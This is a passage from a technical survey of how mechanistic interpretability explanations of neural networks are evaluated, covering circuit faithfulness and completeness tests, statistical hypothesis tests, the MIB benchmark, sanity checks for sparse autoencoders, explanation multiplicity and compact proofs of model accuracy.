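Let F(C) be the average score gap when only the circuit C runs normally and every other head is set to its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. Let M be the whole network and K a set of heads to knock out. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the network.
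- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every K within the circuit, so the two also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large, so each head matters in at least one situation.

Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism, C1 and C2, either of which is enough to produce a gap of 3. C1 is perfectly faithful, because F(M) and F(C1) are both 3. But it is incomplete, because knocking out C1 reduces the circuit's gap to 0, while the network still produces a gap of 3 using C2. The two copies together are complete and minimal. Removing a head from C1 makes no difference while C2 is intact, but if C2 is the set K that has already been removed, it reduces the gap from 3 to 0.

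The IOI circuit scored within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, achieving 87% of its performance. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.1, so ranking circuits by faithfulness alone would put the less complete explanation first.

Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues knocked out random subsets or whole groups of heads, the circuit did well and the cruder circuit did much worse. But when they built K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, the mismatch reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal gap, and the cruder circuit did about equally badly. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the gap by only about 1%.

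Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

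### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The criteria do not specify how faithful or complete a circuit has to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces them with five statistical tests. Each test starts from a default claim, called the null hypothesis, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

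| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference for comparison | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the network on 40–60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from one half | A coin whose bias is within that range | The circuit and the network perform differently |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the intact network's | HSIC, a measure of any dependence between two sets of scores | The same measure after shuffling one set | The rest of the network still carries relevant information |
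| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges does | Share of irrelevant edges whose removal matters less | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | That edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits of a chosen size | The circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits |
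| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | 100 random circuits, from the whole network or from outside the circuit | The circuit is unusually important |

Researchers build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has enough edges. The minimality test assumes that a random path added to the circuit is irrelevant. It uses a stricter significance level when it checks many edges, because some would otherwise fail by chance.

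As an example of the sufficiency test, suppose a circuit is more faithful than 96 of 100 random circuits. If its true chance of beating a random circuit were only 90%, the probability of 96 or more wins would be

p = Σ C(100, k) · 0.9^k · 0.1^(100−k), summed from k = 96 to 100, ≈ 0.024

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons the circuit wins. Since 0.024 is below 0.05, we reject the null hypothesis and the circuit passes. With 95 wins, p would be 0.058 and the circuit would not pass, even though it won more than 90% of the comparisons.

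A circuit passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests if the null hypothesis is rejected, and the other three if it is not. A small dataset therefore makes those three easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

The tests covered four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks and two that had been built into networks. Two of the discovered circuits, for indirect object identification (IOI) and "greater-than", are in GPT-2 Small. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The other two, for induction and docstrings, are in tiny transformers. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

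| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass by design | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed because the paper's main text describes the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from the irrelevant ones.

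The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the network and ignores by how much, so failing it means less than it seems to. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the network would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Shi and colleagues could not run the test on the built-in circuits, because these score exactly the same as their networks, so neither ever outscores the other.

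The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the edges of the IOI circuit without making either circuit noticeably less faithful.

All four discovered circuits did better than chance. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the network's edges. This is a weaker result than the 90% figure suggests, because even a random circuit this large can be missing an essential edge. If it kept each edge with 90% probability, it would contain every edge of a 100-edge circuit only about once in 38,000 tries. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random edges from outside it.

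Strangely, in the partial necessity test for IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the network with one from an altered input did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the researchers replaced the activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a more general statistical procedure. Researchers repeatedly draw an input and an intervention, score the result on a bounded scale and estimate the average score across draws. The guarantees hold even if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they like. On IOI circuits, the procedure showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods, and that results depended on how researchers chose the interventions. *High-Dimensional Statistics*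 (2026), a survey of that field, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general, and suggests that statisticians develop a measure of how much variance a circuit explains.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers often evaluate automatic methods by whether they recover a published circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, counts a component as correct only if it belongs to the canonical circuit from earlier work. The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains unnecessary edges and may omit important components, so a better method could score worse. Separate analyses of the same behaviour can also reach different conclusions. AI agents that search for circuits may also have been trained on text describing the published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which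 GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads, and lists specific heads.

One solution is to build a network that implements a chosen mechanism. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, translates programs written in a small language called RASP directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. The built-in circuits that Shi and colleagues tested came from two such programs, one that reverses a short sequence and one that calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x".

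Compiled weights may look quite unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit. The training uses interchange interventions, adjusting the weights until swapping activations changes the output as the chosen algorithm predicts, and until components outside the circuit have no effect. On these networks, the search method ACDC found the true circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing did. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which needs far fewer runs of the network.

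Both kinds of network are probably easier to analyse than natural ones. The InterpBench networks are very small, and each performs a single algorithmic task, whereas a language model's heads may serve many tasks. Their designers also remove the things that made the IOI circuit difficult, such as backup heads and small contributions from elsewhere in the network. A method that fails on these networks is probably unreliable, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on a language model. InterpBench also specifies its circuits as whole components such as heads, so testing methods that look for directions within activations would require networks trained to match a more detailed specification.

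### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines one InterpBench network with four natural models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its two tracks share four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for finding the activations that represent a given variable, and adds a fifth task about facts such as which continent a city is on.

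The circuit track defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the right answer's lead over the answer to an altered input, and m(∅) is that lead when every activation comes from the altered input. If the whole network's lead is 4, the fully patched network's is −4 and the circuit's is 2, then f is 6/8, or 75%.

Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size. Higher is better, and a method scores well by finding components that help the model get the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. The best score is 0, and a method scores well by matching the model, including its weaknesses.

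The best methods estimated the effect of patching from gradients or learned which edges to keep. Patching each edge takes a separate run, but attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output. Suppose the output is h², and patching changes h from 3 to 1. The output falls by 8. The slope at h = 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates a change of 6 × (−2) = −12. Integrated gradients use the average slope between 3 and 1, which is 4, and give the correct answer of 4 × (−2) = −8. The result is still approximate in a full network, but Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually did better than basic attribution patching. Circuits made of edges also outperformed circuits made of whole components.

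The InterpBench network did not predict these rankings well. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a version of edge attribution patching that inserts average activations scored 0.78 at identifying the network's true edges, where 1 is perfect. A version that uses integrated gradients and activations from altered inputs scored only 0.71, but it had the better CMD in 10 of 11 combinations of natural model and task. One network is too few to reject testing on known circuits, but the result shows why the benchmark also needs natural models.

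Arad and colleagues organised a competition on the benchmark in late 2025, with hidden test data that included names absent from the public sets. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and no method was best overall. A method that discards edges whose estimated effects change sign between samples of the data did especially well on CMD, but it did much worse than the simplest gradient method on multiple-choice questions with Llama (0.45 compared with 0.09, where lower is better). An average of four methods did best on CPR, although the team tested it on only three combinations. IOI left little room for improvement, because integrated gradients already had a CMD of 0.04 or less on all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The benchmark still accepts submissions. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) keeps edge attribution patching with integrated gradients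 as its recommended default.

Newer methods have higher reported CPR scores, but a higher score does not always mean a better explanation of the model. The method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) averages 2.13, so its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full models do. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that most of the CPR lead of another recent method, MAttr, comes from scores above 1. Leaving out the opposing components helps someone who wants to find the useful ones, but an explanation of the model should include both.

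### SAE features and raw activations

In the second track, researchers choose a variable in an algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition, and look for activations that represent it. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. DAS, which learns a rotation of the activations for the purpose, generally did best. Mueller and colleagues also tried learning which numbers to swap, choosing either from the raw dimensions of an activation or from the features of an SAE. The SAE features were generally no better. These scores from Arad and colleagues are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

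| Variable | Model | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Order of the multiple-choice answer | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Multiple-choice answer itself | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |

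SAE features had a lower average than raw dimensions in all 12 comparisons. At the best layer, they were ahead in three comparisons, by one percentage point each time. This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to locate a variable that researchers have already named, at least in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the only two models with SAE results. Work on circuits also suggests that raw units can be enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be compact even when researchers describe them using individual neurons.

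The main challenge to the negative result is that MIB gives every method the variable in advance, so it cannot test whether SAEs find concepts that nobody thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs for this purpose. The defence seems fair, but it doesn't overturn the negative result. Someone who discovers a concept with an SAE may still need another method to find out where and how the model uses it.

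DAS no longer has the highest scores. One team in the competition added non-linear functions to its training and raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 83–84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model, a problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. A simpler version of the method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but neither version has been tested with the control experiments that would rule this problem out.

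### Registering predictions in advance

Researchers usually choose their measure, ablation and threshold after they have begun studying a network, and can keep adjusting them until a claim passes. Shi and colleagues warn that their own tests are open to this. Someone who ran independent tests of 15 false hypotheses at the 5% level would have a 54% chance of seeing at least one pass by luck. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited papers in the field and found that most did not include a test that their claim could fail.

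Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a pipeline with three stages:

1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it and its threshold before generating any test data, and then test it on new networks.
2. **Intervene:** alter the mechanism, with controls for other explanations, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
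3. **Validate:** test the claim under conditions unlike the original ones, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, an early design that reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its activations back in at each step. The claim was about dimensions of those activations that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the registered prediction scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92% of the true cases. Editing the weights behind the proposed mechanism broke it in all 393 trials. The claim also held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

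Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. This may be the most useful result, because it shows that the procedure can reject plausible ideas as well as confirm them. But Elman networks are much simpler than language models, and one well-chosen mechanism is little evidence of how often the pipeline would give a clear answer elsewhere.

The pipeline is designed to test claims about whole populations of networks, so it needs many newly trained ones. Researchers cannot train 300 new copies of a large language model to test a claim about one of its circuits. They could still register predictions for new prompts, as Wang and colleagues might have done before testing prompts that repeat both names, but correct predictions would support the claim only for that model.

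## When several explanations fit the same network

Rival claims about a network can pass the same test. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Statisticians use the same word for quantities they can recover uniquely from data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the statistical definition to neural networks. Researchers first choose the questions that an explanation should answer about the network, the explanations they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

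L(e) = E_q [ D(true answer to q, answer given by e) ]

where E_q averages over the questions q. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

The smallest example in the paper is a network that receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it into two activations, A and B. It outputs 1 if either activation is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set the activations outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output on both inputs, so researchers cannot use ordinary faithfulness to choose between them.

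Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse because it rejects {A, B} and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule can break this tie fairly, since A and B are interchangeable. Interventions show that {A, B} is the correct circuit. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} doesn't include A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way.

Testing more interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that predict every result perfectly. Here it was obvious which interventions to try, but finding the ones that distinguish competing explanations of a large network is an unsolved problem.

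### Counting the explanations of a small logic network

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, and required the gates to be consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in all.
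- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent those gates. They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The large totals partly reflect how freely the method assigns labels. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Both labels correctly describe something we can read from the neuron. The method also counts two circuits separately even if they differ by one edge. The finding that both algorithms passed the interchange test in the same network is harder to dismiss.

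Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one map.

Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, which might also reduce the number of explanations, but it is much larger. The closest evidence comes from a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, but those layers had only three neurons each, and nobody could search the rest of the network.

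### How much an analyst's choices change the result

For a real language model, researchers can at least measure how much their conclusions depend on their methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a provider might use a circuit as evidence.

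Mahale studied the IOI task in GPT-2 Small and registered the analysis plan before the main experiment, along with abstracts for either outcome. The plan covered every combination of options for seven analysis choices, with each option taken from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the required threshold, so 7,561 remained.

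A fixed computer program turned each circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of combinations, n_c is the number that produced statement c, and the sum covers all the statements. The flip rate was 0.73, above Mahale's preset instability threshold of 0.20. The maximum possible rate with nine statements is 0.89. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41% of the results, and "late layers, sparse" for 28%.

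The table shows the flip rate that remains if all analysts make one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice | Options | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Objective for the circuit search | 6 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| How to alter the input | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
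| Version of the prompt | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

Agreeing on the metric removes only 0.14 because the other six choices still vary, and together they can change the statement. The figure of 0.594 also depends heavily on comprehensiveness, a metric that measures the damage from removing the circuit. Nearly all the combinations that used comprehensiveness produced a circuit, while 63–78% of the combinations that used each of the other metrics produced none. As a result, comprehensiveness is the shared metric in about 77% of the pairs that have one.

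The size of the circuit matters more than any of the seven choices. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and among circuits of the same size the flip rate was only 0.27. Much of the original 0.73 therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones, which can produce different statements even if one contains the other. A third of the results came from circuits with 10 edges. Accuracy at the smallest sizes was close to 50%, no better than guessing between the two names, so an analyst who checked it would probably not submit such a circuit.

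Even the 0.27 is above Mahale's threshold. Random circuits of the same size had a flip rate of 0.42, so the search does better than chance, but not reliably enough for two analysts to agree. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

Circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation, which would make the disagreement matter less. To check, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Agreement was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the circuits were not interchangeable. These results cover one model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on a Pythia model but had not yet done so.

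### Controls on untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by applying them to a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question. Researchers can easily make such a network by replacing trained weights with random ones.

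Suppose a method gives the trained network some score, and researchers repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's representations of their names. The model's input embeddings, the numbers that initially represent each token, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced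 this to 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

Random layers do well because they pass on much of the information in the words themselves. A method that finds structure in an untrained network has found either a property of the input or an artifact of the method. Its result on the trained network is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the result on the untrained one. The sentiment experiment removes probe accuracy as evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, but it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about it, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

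SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They scored the features with a common automatic procedure, in which a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict where the feature is active. Features from trained and randomised models often had similar scores, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time it appeared, so the procedure needs some regularity in the input.

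In the randomised models, a typical feature responded to one token or a handful of them at every depth, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score cannot distinguish an abstract feature from one that detects a single word. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

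*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at isolating known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model.

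The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against SAEs. In the first two versions, the other half of the SAE trained as usual. In the third, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 (where 1 is a perfect match) with a direction originally at right angles to it.

Korznikov and colleagues got clearer evidence by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time and some were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

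### A stress test for attention heads

A comparison with a random network can show that training made a difference, but not what a component contributes. Researchers often conclude that an attention head performs an operation from three results that would also occur if the head only carried general information about the prompt: removing the head hurts performance on the task, a probe can read the task from the head's activation, and restoring the original activation recovers the performance.

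Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to separate these explanations in three language models with 7–8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The test moves a head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into one that asks for another. If the head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add.

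On questions about adding and subtracting times, one head in the Qwen model passed on general information about the source prompt, and Quirke found no sign that it carried a specific instruction to add. Two earlier results were consistent with such an instruction. Restoring the head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, and moving the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.34.

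Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. In some cases the transfer had almost no effect or the wrong effect, and in others the controls had an effect similar to the transfer's.

Some head may still carry such an instruction. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the test may not be sensitive enough. A related intervention inserted a known task into an ambiguous prompt and raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer built to check the method, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in one of three training runs. The other two never formed a signal strong enough to test. None of these checks involved moving the activation of an attention head.

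### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

Calling a set of components "the circuit" for a task suggests that no other circuit would do, which an ordinary patching experiment cannot show. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims in 50 papers and estimated that about half of the field's claims are worded too strongly. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims under human supervision and graded the method and the wording of each one separately on Pearl's three levels. "Predicts" counted as associational, "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

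The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims, by one level in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%. Seven AI models then regraded the same claims using the same written rules. The share they rated too strong ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. The figure for Opus 4.5, one of the seven, fell to 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They had set a target of 0.6, and alpha was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording. All seven models gave the same wording grade to 34% of the claims.

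The disagreement is understandable because the rules are debatable. In the audit, "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim, but the same paper's checklist for avoiding overclaiming gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Graders also had to treat "may encode" as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that failed only because of conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper whose wording they considered too strong reported results that several groups had replicated.

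### Reporting, narrowing or accepting the alternatives

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines for auditing such claims, including tests on random baselines.

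One response is to report every explanation that fits. For the network with two routes, ordinary runs would justify only the statement that either A or B is enough to produce the output. This works well for three candidates, but nobody could use a list of 45,543, and nobody can compile the full list for a language model. A practical substitute is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable methods and report how often the conclusion changes. Mahale proposes that regulators accept a claim only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, and the most common claim about GPT-2 reached only 41%. Such a rule would catch unstable claims, but a claim could still pass if all the methods shared a flaw.

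Researchers could also claim only what the surviving explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues note that the detail needed depends on the use. Steering a model may require only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. If several SAEs agree on a subspace but divide it into different features, their results might support steering but not editing.

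Explanations that fit the same network sometimes differ on what people most want to know. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might represent "doctor" or "male". Either explanation accounts for the neuron's response to male doctors, but the model infers a person's gender from their profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". Finding out which it represents requires a kind of input absent from the training data, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

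A third response is to accept several explanations as correct. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. A program that computes x + x can likewise be described as doubling x or as adding x to itself, and both descriptions are right. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable for someone who only needs explanations that predict or control a network's behaviour. Someone who believes that each network implements one particular algorithm will still want evidence that identifies which one.

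Accepting several explanations makes sense if they describe the same facts in different ways, as with the neuron that computes a + b and can serve as AND or OR. But explanations that imply different results for a possible experiment cannot all be right. In the network with two routes, for example, the circuits {A} and {B} imply different results for switching off A.

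## Short proofs of accuracy as a measure of understanding

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to establish how often it is right without running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test explanations of networks. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

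Two proofs about a network's accuracy are always available. One is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a huge amount of computation and requires no understanding. The other is to note that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove that accuracy is high with little computation.

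### What the proof contains

A proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that a certain calculation never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation on the network's actual weights. The second part is far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure tightness by dividing the proven accuracy, or bound, by the true accuracy. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and the proof guarantees 60%, the tightness is two thirds.

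The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can lower it but never push it above the true accuracy. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false hypothesis can raise the score. The drawback is that the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation" because it replaces the unexplained parts with their most harmful values instead of zeros or averages.

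Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead on every input in a group. If we can show that the rest of the network changes this lead by at most 3, we have proved that the network is right on the entire group. If we can only show that it changes the lead by at most 6, we have to count every input in the group as wrong, even if the network gets them all right.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

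Gross and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with one attention head and no MLP, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random initializations, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers, largely regardless of their order or of which number comes last. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so on the input (20, 5, 21, 3), the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest. The output weights then raise the score of whichever number the head attends to. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

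The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the number of operations by more than 64.

A much shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what each number contributes, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the most harmful of them alone. To prove that the network is right on (3, 17, 40, 9), it is roughly enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as (3, 3, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9). There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations of three numbers, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each. This "cubic" proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

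Still shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers, but they require more information about attention. In one of the networks, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while copying a smaller number could typically favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. But a number 1 below the largest gets 3.4 times less attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 13. For a number 3 below the largest, the effect shrinks to about 1 point. The proof therefore doesn't have to consider which smaller numbers are present if they are all at least a few below the largest.

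The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained values rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | What it uses | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | Separate paths through the network, and averaging by attention | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
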